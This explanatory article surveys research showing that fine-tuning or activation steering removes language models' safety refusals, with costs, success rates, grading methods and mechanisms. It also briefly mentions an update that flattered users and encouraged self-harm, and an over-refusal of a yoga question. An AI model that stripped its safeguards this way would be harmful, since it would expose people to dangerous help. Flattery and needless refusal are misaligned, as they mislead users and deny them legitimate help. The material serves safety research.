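# How fine-tuning removes a model's safety training, and who is responsible for preventing it

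## Safety training, fine-tuning and the ways a model is released

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a small, chosen set of examples. Businesses use it to fit a general model to their own work, but it can also undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. The model had complied fully with 1.8% of a set of harmful test requests before the fine-tuning, and it complied fully with 88.8% afterwards.

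The weakness has outlasted GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now obsolete. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of altering a model on 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. All 21 had at most about 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. For each, at least one method produced a model that answered harmful requests and kept most of its general ability.

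### What safety training changes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, and developers have found that knowledge hard to remove later. After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to decline them.

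Safety training comes after pretraining and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Developers commonly use two methods. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. The most relevant result here is that the model refuses requests its training marked as harmful.

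Safety training adjusts the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a separate part of the model for refusing. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still contain the explanation, because safety training has changed which reply is likely. Anyone who can train the weights can also change the refusals, using the same kind of procedure that produced them. A filter on a company's servers is a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs, so training the model does not alter it.

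### The fine-tuning objective

Qi and colleagues write fine-tuning as a search for the best change to the weights:

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\; \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here θ is the weights of the developer's finished model, and Δθ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. There are m training examples, numbered by i. Each has a system prompt s_i (the standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before a conversation), a user's message u_i and a target answer a_i. The probability that the model, with its changed weights, would produce exactly that answer to that prompt is p. Taking the negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The sum is the total penalty, and "argmin" means the Δθ that makes this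 total smallest. Fine-tuning therefore looks for the weight change that makes the target answers most likely, given the prompts. In practice, the training program works towards that minimum in small steps.

The sum covers only the m examples. It has no term that rewards refusing or penalises changes in how the model handles other requests. Training moves the weights towards whatever the target answers do, whether they explain insurance claims politely or comply with harmful requests. Benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data with no intention of weakening safety, can still change the model's refusals because nothing in the objective preserves them. The formula doesn't explain why ten examples should change the answers to hundreds of requests outside the set, which depends on how the weights encode safety training.

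Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training only small added matrices, whose product is the change to the weights. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that proposed the method, reported that fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 this way involved up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and needed a third of the memory.

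### Three kinds of access

How much a user can do to a model's refusals depends on how the model reaches that user.

| | Hosted model | Hosted model with a fine-tuning API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | Answers | Answers from a version trained on the user's data | The weights |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer runs them | Developer runs them | User can leave them out |
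| Monitoring and bans | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| Checks on fine-tuning data | No fine-tuning | Developer can inspect the data | None |
| Withdrawal | Developer can replace or shut down the model | Developer can also shut down customers' versions | Existing copies stay in use |
| Refusals in the weights | Users can only try to get around them with prompts | Customers' data can change them | Anyone can change them |

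A hosted model stays on the company's servers, and users send it text and receive text back. Some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get past the model's refusals, but refusals are only one of several safeguards. The company can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse, block particular answers, and withdraw a model that behaves badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

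A fine-tuning API is a service through which customers fine-tune a company's model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets private access to the tuned model. The company keeps all its outside safeguards and can also screen the uploaded examples, mix in examples of refusal, or test the tuned model before switching it on. However, it no longer has sole control of the weights, because the customer's data now determines Δθ. The company can still shut down the tuned models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and customers' fine-tuned versions of it.

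OpenAI is also winding down the kind of service that Qi and colleagues used. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to train an adapter, a small add-on to the frozen model, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google then hosts. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several of Meta's Llama models. Llama models are also open-weight, so people can use the same model with or without a company's filters.

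Once a model's weights are public, users run the software themselves and can leave out any filter the developer published with it. No company sees their requests, and the developer cannot recall the model. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. They point out that if gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it but could not have reached the copies already made. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Some proposed defences act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards, but Hossain and colleagues observe that these depend on the provider controlling the fine-tuning. Open-weight developers don't control it, so they have to rely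 on what they built into the model before release.

### Measuring the damage

A change to a model's weights, or to the internal activations it computes while processing a prompt, counts as tampering if it weakens the model's safeguards, even unintentionally. Researchers measure how much the safeguards have weakened by giving the model harmful requests before and after the change and grading its replies.

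The harmfulness rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive the worst grade for compliance. Qi and colleagues gathered 330 such requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. They had GPT-4, a stronger model, grade each reply from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does everything the request asked, in clear breach of the policy). Four of the researchers then graded 400 replies themselves. Their grades had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4's, but exact agreement on the five-point scale was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.79 when replies were classed only as harmful or not. A jump from 1.8% to 88.8% is far too large to be explained by disagreements over grading, but they could easily explain a difference of a few percentage points between two models.

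The measured rate of harmful replies depends heavily on the grader. When Qi and colleagues regraded the replies of the same ten-example model, OpenAI's moderation filter, which looks mainly for toxic or explicit language, flagged 10% of them, while a search for stock refusal phrases counted 77% as compliant. The filter can miss calm, well-written instructions for fraud because they contain nothing toxic, and the phrase search can count a reply as a refusal because it includes the word "illegal", even if it goes on to explain the crime.

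Graders can err in the other direction too, by treating every reply that is not a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their alternative, the StrongREJECT score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully and convincingly a model answers a harmful request:

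$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it does not, so any refusal scores zero. A grading model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. The score for a reply that isn't a refusal is the average of the two, so a reply rated 3 for being specific and 5 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. A rambling reply with nothing usable in it also scores zero. The test set has 313 requests in six categories. On 1,361 replies, the score differed from the median judgement of five paid labellers by 0.08 on average, while a search for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48.

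The StrongREJECT score has held up reasonably well. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of grader can materially change a study's conclusion, and that StrongREJECT performed consistently well on both of its datasets. It also found that graders in general did worse on ambiguous replies that were not refusals. Harmfulness rates and average StrongREJECT scores cannot be converted into each other, because a harmfulness rate of 50% means that half the replies complied completely, while an average score of 0.5 could also mean that every reply was half useful.

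Neither number measures how capable the altered model still is, so careful researchers test that too. Qi and colleagues used MT-Bench, which rates general answers from 1 to 10, on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had trained on 100 harmful examples. It scored 7.46, against 8.00 for the original. (They did not report this test for the ten-example version.) For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues select the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, the search for the highest StrongREJECT score reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The model's replies looked dangerous, but it had lost most of the ability that would have made it useful to a criminal. This is probably partly because the StrongREJECT requests are deliberately simple enough that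 a person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour.

A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much tampering it withstands before it fails while the model stays useful. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If so, tamper resistance can increase the amount of fine-tuning and data needed to remove a safeguard, but can't make removal impossible. That leaves open whether developers can make safeguards last long enough to matter, and who is responsible for making sure they do. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a well-behaved model into a chatbot for high school students, using only harmless lessons, and doesn't notice that the model has stopped refusing some requests it used to refuse. The company relied on the developer's test of the original model, so nobody tested the fine-tuned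 version that the students use.

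## How little fine-tuning removes refusals

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, and the set of 10 was enough to remove most of its refusals. They repeated each run on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had trained with instruction tuning and several rounds of reinforcement learning on safety data. GPT-4 again graded the replies to the same 330 requests. None of those requests appeared in the training sets, and each model had the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so any change in its answers came from the change in its weights.

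| Harmfulness rate | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused few requests after fine-tuning on ten examples. Llama-2-7b-Chat complied fully with half of the requests after ten examples and with four-fifths after either 50 or 100. Its ten-example run took five gradient steps, or five adjustments to the model's weights. Ten examples are too few to include one from each of the test's 11 categories, so the compliance must have spread to kinds of request that the training set left out. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model.

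Qi and colleagues wrote another ten examples that contained nothing toxic but trained the model to be more obedient. In the most damaging runs, fine-tuning on them raised the harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to 72.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

### The same result on other models

Two other teams published similar findings in the same month. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 100 harmful questions with answers. They tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects they had kept out of the training data. The models gave prohibited answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before fine-tuning, and to between 98% and 99.5% afterwards.

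Meta had used about 100,000 examples in the safety training of one of these models, Llama-2-13B-Chat. Fine-tuning it on fifty harmful examples was enough to make it answer 93% of the questions. The fine-tuning data was entirely in English, but the model also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese translation and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each. Yang and colleagues also found that none of the eight models' average scores on six tests of general ability fell by more than one percentage point.

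Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned a much larger model, which had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. They spent less than $200 and used one GPU, the kind of processor usually used to train and run language models. The original model refused 744 of their 783 harmful requests (95%), while the fine-tuned one refused five (0.6%). After fine-tuning, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, went from 62% to 63%.

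Lermen and colleagues counted refusals but didn't grade how useful the other answers were, so an evasive or empty answer would count as a success. The steady MMLU score makes it unlikely that the model had lost its general abilities, but it doesn't show that the harmful answers were useful.

The cost of removing refusals fell quickly over the following year. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that standard fine-tuning removed the safety training of Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than $0.50, and of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It estimated that the same job took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The result fits in an adapter of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of the model, so one person can do the training and any number of others can use it, at almost no cost per user.

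Newer models have not kept their refusals noticeably better. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper on preserving refusals during fine-tuning, includes attacks that fine-tune Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models on ten examples. After ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, the Gemma model refused fewer than 30% of the harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. The more capable 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost most of its refusals.

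Microsoft (2026) trained 15 open-weight models on only one example, using a different kind of training, and reported that this reliably weakened the refusals of all 15. The largest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has about 20 billion parameters. It became more compliant in every category of a standard safety benchmark, although the example belonged to only one category. However, the number of examples does not measure the total amount of training, because a training program can use the same example many times.

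### Losing refusals by accident

Most companies that fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove refusals, as these researchers were, so Qi and colleagues also tested the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on a widely used collection of harmless instructions and helpful answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate differs from the earlier 1.8% because this experiment used a different system prompt.) A second harmless collection raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. A third, which taught Llama to discuss images, raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%.

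These increases are much smaller than those from harmful examples, but the researchers produced them with ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama they followed Meta's official recommendations, and more aggressive settings generally weakened refusals further. In every run on harmless data that they broke down by category, refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects. A company that checked its new model with a few requests about violence could easily miss the change.

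Accidental loss of safety training needs different remedies from deliberate attacks. Screening uploads and banning customers do not help when the data is harmless and the customer is honest. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters can catch openly harmful examples but let harmless ones through, which makes accidental loss harder to prevent.

An attacker also tests the model and so knows that its refusals are gone. A company that fine-tunes on harmless data has no reason to check, and the people who receive the harmful answers may be its own customers or, in the case of a school chatbot, children. But the company wants its model to be safe, so it would probably accept a safer training method or run a safety test afterwards if told to, while an attacker would skip both. Attacks should therefore be measured by the worst result a determined person can produce,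 and accidents by the typical result of ordinary fine-tuning multiplied by the very large number of people who do it.

Researchers still disagree about how bad the typical result is. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a severe loss of refusals after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. Their models gave unsafe answers to almost none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, and to as many as 85.7% afterwards. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. Some earlier researchers had blamed a small number of unusual examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on random examples and on those with the least conflict, and refusals collapsed to a similar degree in both cases. If they are right, removing the conflicting examples from a harmless dataset would not solve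 the problem.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council reached a milder conclusion in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They tried to train models as a practitioner would, judging each version by how well it did its intended task. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, then asked each one 1,840 safety questions. On the four datasets where they could check the answers, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and later fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished about where they started. Only the smallest model became more harmful on average, and one model improved.

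The researchers also found that some of the apparent harm came from the grader. Two of the datasets trained models to reply with a single letter or word, and some models then answered safety questions the same way. When a model answered "B" to a request for help with a crime, the automatic grader often marked the answer unsafe, counting a lost ability to hold a conversation as a loss of safety. On a more conversational dataset, where this problem was unlikely, the conclusion still depended on which grader and benchmark the researchers used.

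The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both found that the loss comes early in fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used low-rank adaptation throughout, and Guo and colleagues found that this method reduces the early loss, though the protection weakens with more data. Guo and colleagues also measured the loss in models they had safety-trained themselves, and that training may be more fragile than a large company's. Qi and colleagues had already noticed that additional passes through harmless data do not always increase harmfulness. They suspected that overtraining made the model worse at answering harmful requests, which is not the same as restoring its refusals.

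Fine-tuning on harmless data can seriously weaken a model's refusals or barely affect them, and nobody can yet predict which will happen for a given model and dataset. To find out, a company has to test the fine-tuned model, preferably by reading some of its answers as well as running them through a grader.

### A worst-case test of 21 models

The early demonstrations each used one or two recipes, so a model that kept its refusals might have lost them under a different recipe. For *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues searched for the recipe that worked best against each model. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had modified to resist tampering. They also tested several base models, which have had pretraining but none of the later training. A base model has few trained refusals to lose, so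 its result mainly indicates how useful tampering can make it to a wrongdoer.

Two of the nine tampering methods were fine-tuning on harmless data, and six used harmful data in various forms. The ninth left the weights alone and altered the model's internal activations while it answered. The researchers ran 40 trials with different settings for each pair of model and method, more than 7,500 in all. From each set of 40, they kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score.

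Every model's worst StrongREJECT score was above 0.74, and for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The score combines whether a model refuses with how specific and convincing its replies are. Averaged over the malicious methods, the tampered Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of the harmful requests, and its replies scored about 4.8 out of 5 for being specific and for being convincing.

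The attacker's choice of method made little difference. The most effective method averaged 0.84 across the models, while plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with low-rank adaptation. A developer therefore cannot count on attackers lacking specialist knowledge. Harmless data did much less damage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 under the two harmless methods, compared with 0.85 under the malicious ones. The 0.35 probably overstates the damage from a typical accident, because it comes from the most harmful of 40 trials, and a business fine-tuning a model for customer service would not be searching for the most harmful settings.

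Some of the scores can mislead if used to rank models. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 after tampering, among the highest in the study, but it had scored 0.64 before tampering, so its safety training was weak to begin with. Very small models scored lower after tampering, which can reflect poor answers rather than resistance. When Hossain and colleagues separated the parts of the score, they found that the smallest Qwen base model refused about as often as the 8-billion-parameter one but scored lower because its harmful answers were lower in quality.

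The scores also depend on the grader. For the main results, a general-purpose language model applied the StrongREJECT rubric. With a smaller model trained specifically for grading, the average score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.76, but the broad pattern stayed the same.

### Why the limit on lost capability matters

Without the 10% limit, the search would have favoured useless models, like the version of Qwen3-8B that fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. To qualify under the limit, a version of that model had to score at least about 53%.

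The search goes wrong in this way because the StrongREJECT score doesn't measure whether answers are correct. Heavier training can raise the score by removing the last few refusals. It can also destroy much of the model's knowledge, but that lowers the score only if the answers become vague or unconvincing. A confident, detailed description of a procedure could still earn full marks even if anyone who followed it would fail.

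The limit would be of little value if a model could keep its MMLU-Pro score while losing other abilities. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, it also lowered scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. MMLU-Pro is therefore a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for these abilities. The researchers also used a sample of 560 questions to save computing time. Chance alone can move a score from a sample that size by around two percentage points, so some models near the limit may have ended up on the wrong side of it.

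The 10% limit is a matter of judgement. Raising it to 20% allowed higher harmfulness scores, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A real attacker would have no fixed limit. Someone who only needed a model to write fraudulent emails might accept a large loss of general knowledge, but someone seeking help with a difficult scientific problem might find even a 10% loss too much.

### Compliance and real help

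Even with a limit on lost capability, a high score shows only that a model will answer harmful requests and still does well on an exam, not that its answers would help someone cause harm. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) measured refusals separately from the ability to help cause harm in six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and described reduced refusals as "necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability".

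Two versions of the same model, Qwen3-4B, illustrate the difference. Halloran fine-tuned both on data that included harmful examples, then gave each 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. The ordinary version's refusal rate on the StrongREJECT requests fell from 99.4% to 24.6%, and the share of cyberattack requests on which it gave useful help rose from 67.7% to 97.8%. Fine-tuning made the other version, which works through problems step by step before answering, more willing to help but less able. Its refusal rate fell from 81.2% to 34.8%, but the share of cyberattack requests on which it gave useful help also fell, from 80.5% to 60.1%.

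Fine-tuning also made the six models less reliable. The share of summaries containing factual errors rose by an average of 41 percentage points on one test, and general helpfulness fell by an average of 13.4%. The size of these losses evidently depends on the method and the data. Halloran also tested a kind of tampering that involves no training, and it reduced helpfulness by only 2.2%. Yang and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues had found almost no loss of general ability after fine-tuning.

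Halloran's test is closer to real misuse than a count of refusals, but it still relies on judging text. None of these studies measured whether people with a tampered model accomplish more than people with an ordinary search engine. Lermen and colleagues, who removed nearly all of Llama 2's refusals, thought the models of that time had limited potential for misuse. They worried more about later models, which would have more dangerous abilities but the same kind of refusals.

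### Larger and newer models

There is less evidence for larger models. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of trials on two models above 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. A second method produced nearly equal scores for the two Qwen models, 0.88 and 0.89. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones in these tests. Their higher scores may partly reflect better answers, since a more capable model can be more specific and convincing once it complies.

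Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the largest Llama 3 model in any of these studies, dates from 2024. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are much more capable, but most public evidence about them concerns the models as their developers built them. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2026) published a joint assessment of the ability of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to carry out cyberattacks. They examined the model before Moonshot made the weights public and did not fine-tune it.

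Kimi K3 may not have needed fine-tuning to attempt cyberattacks. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the agencies' finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests. Moonshot has since released the weights. A fine-tuning test would still be informative about subjects on which the model does refuse, and about how much ability it would keep afterwards.

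Until someone publishes such a test, the claim that the largest models would lose their refusals as easily is an extrapolation. It is a fairly strong one, because the effect has appeared in every model family tested since 2023 and has not weakened between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a much larger model takes more computing power than some individuals may have, but they could still use a version that someone else has modified. In a pilot study of terrorist misuse from July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found that open-weight models modified to remove their refusals had almost no guardrails left.

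## Why refusals come off so easily

A model fine-tuned on ten harmful examples begins to answer hundreds of requests that the examples don't cover, so its refusals of those requests must share something that the training changes. Some researchers have looked for this shared feature in the wording of refusals, and others in the activations that produce them. Other explanations are that safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, or that the loss of refusals is ordinary forgetting. These explanations overlap, but they differ on whether deeper safety training would help.

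### The first few words of an answer

Most refusals begin in nearly the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". For a Gemma model from Google, 96.7% began with "I am unable". The researchers argued that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of these opening tokens. The rest of the refusal then follows from pretraining, because text that starts with "I cannot" seldom goes on to comply with the request.

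The base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the researchers began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. So a developer could make a base model look safe by teaching it little more than an opening phrase.

To find out how far into an answer safety training reaches, the researchers took harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and ran each text through a base model and its safety-trained version. At every token they compared the probabilities that the two models gave for the next one. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

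$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here P(w) is the safety-trained model's probability that the next token is w, and Q(w) is the base model's. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens were possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the safety-trained model gave them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the base model 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence would be about 1.14. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was clearly higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when the safety-trained model's predictions were much closer to the base model's.

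The training data helps to explain this. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, so the data contains no examples of that. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces almost no harmful continuations to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to a training signal that weakens at later tokens, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives it mathematically for standard training methods.

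Fine-tuning acts most strongly on the same few opening tokens. The training penalty is larger when the model was less likely to produce the target answer, and safety training has made compliant openings very unlikely. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the probabilities of the opening tokens changed most, and the harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six weight updates. Requests about fraud and malware get the same opening refusals, so training that makes those openings less likely for one would plausibly do the same for the other.

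A further experiment tested whether the openings were the cause. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens and a weak one for the rest. The harmfulness rate reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% in ordinary fine-tuning. With the weak penalty on every token, it reached 86.2%. An attacker with a copy of the weights would leave the penalty out, but the result is good evidence that the first few tokens matter most.

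The researchers also tried to make the safety training deeper. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on 256 harmful requests whose answers began harmfully and then switched to a refusal, along with harmless examples to preserve its usefulness. The KL divergence rose at later tokens. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model completed it harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. After the researchers fine-tuned it on a harmless task, summarising conversations, its harmfulness rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. But fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still raised the rate to 55.2%.

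This was only a partial test of deeper training, because Meta had not published its training pipeline and the researchers had to add their examples to a finished model. Newer methods affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training and nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. For models that reason before answering, *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a large difference from the base model throughout the reasoning and the final answer. But these measurements describe a model before anyone fine-tunes it, and the 55.2% result is a warning that a model can score well on them and still lose most of its protection.

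### A few directions inside the network

Safety training that is shallow in a model's output may run deeper inside the network. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the activations at certain marker tokens separate harmful from harmless text more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer. A model can therefore have a strong internal signal that a text is harmful and still keep writing it, so the weak point may be the link between that signal and the reply.

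A model's activations at each token are a list of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern across that list that can be more or less strongly present. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction that largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed it, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, without any training. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. If refusals of every kind of crime depend on one direction, fine-tuning that weakens it for a few requests will weaken it for the others.

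Later work has found more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found sets of up to five such directions, at right angles to one another, in models from each of the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Mixtures of the directions in a set also controlled refusal. Some directions were independent in a stricter sense, because suppressing one did not change how strongly another appeared in the activations. In one Gemma model, suppressing several of these independent directions together removed more refusals than suppressing one, so they probably involve more than one mechanism.

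Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction in the models' activations. These directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, which was to make the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models worded their refusals. Suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. A single direction is therefore too simple to describe refusal in general, but it is a fair approximation for the safety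 refusals that attackers want to remove.

The signal that a request is harmful may also be separate from the signal that produces a refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found a different direction for each. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the signal of harm remained.

Guo and colleagues found something similar after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The refusal signal still grew as the text passed through the network's layers, but a signal favouring compliance grew earlier and ended higher. The researchers then copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, but a high figure is expected there because the last layer's activations almost directly determine the next token. Copying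 earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the damage occurs late in the network.

An attacker can aim at a small target, but a business training a model on mathematics lessons has no reason to hit it. Among billions of weights, a change made for an unrelated purpose should nearly always miss a handful of safety-related directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that it does miss them at first. As training continues, the curvature of the fine-tuning objective bends the path of the weights towards those directions. Under the paper's conditions, the distance moved along them grows at least as fast as the square of the training time t. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so early in training it increases at least in proportion to

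$$\lambda\,\gamma^{2}\,t^{4}$$

where λ is how sharply refusals suffer when the weights move in those directions, and γ is how strongly the new task bends the path towards them. Doubling the training time multiplies this quantity by 16, which would look like a sudden collapse after a quiet start.

The theory fits how quickly safety is lost, but other measurements complicate it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness rose early in harmless fine-tuning and later fell. The theory covers only early training, so it cannot explain this pattern. Guo and colleagues agree that safety depends on a few directions in the weights, but they found that safety training had made the model about 100 times less sensitive along those directions in most layers. The sensitivity returned in the last layers after fine-tuning, whereas Springer and colleagues assume that it is high from the start.

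### Knowledge left over from pretraining

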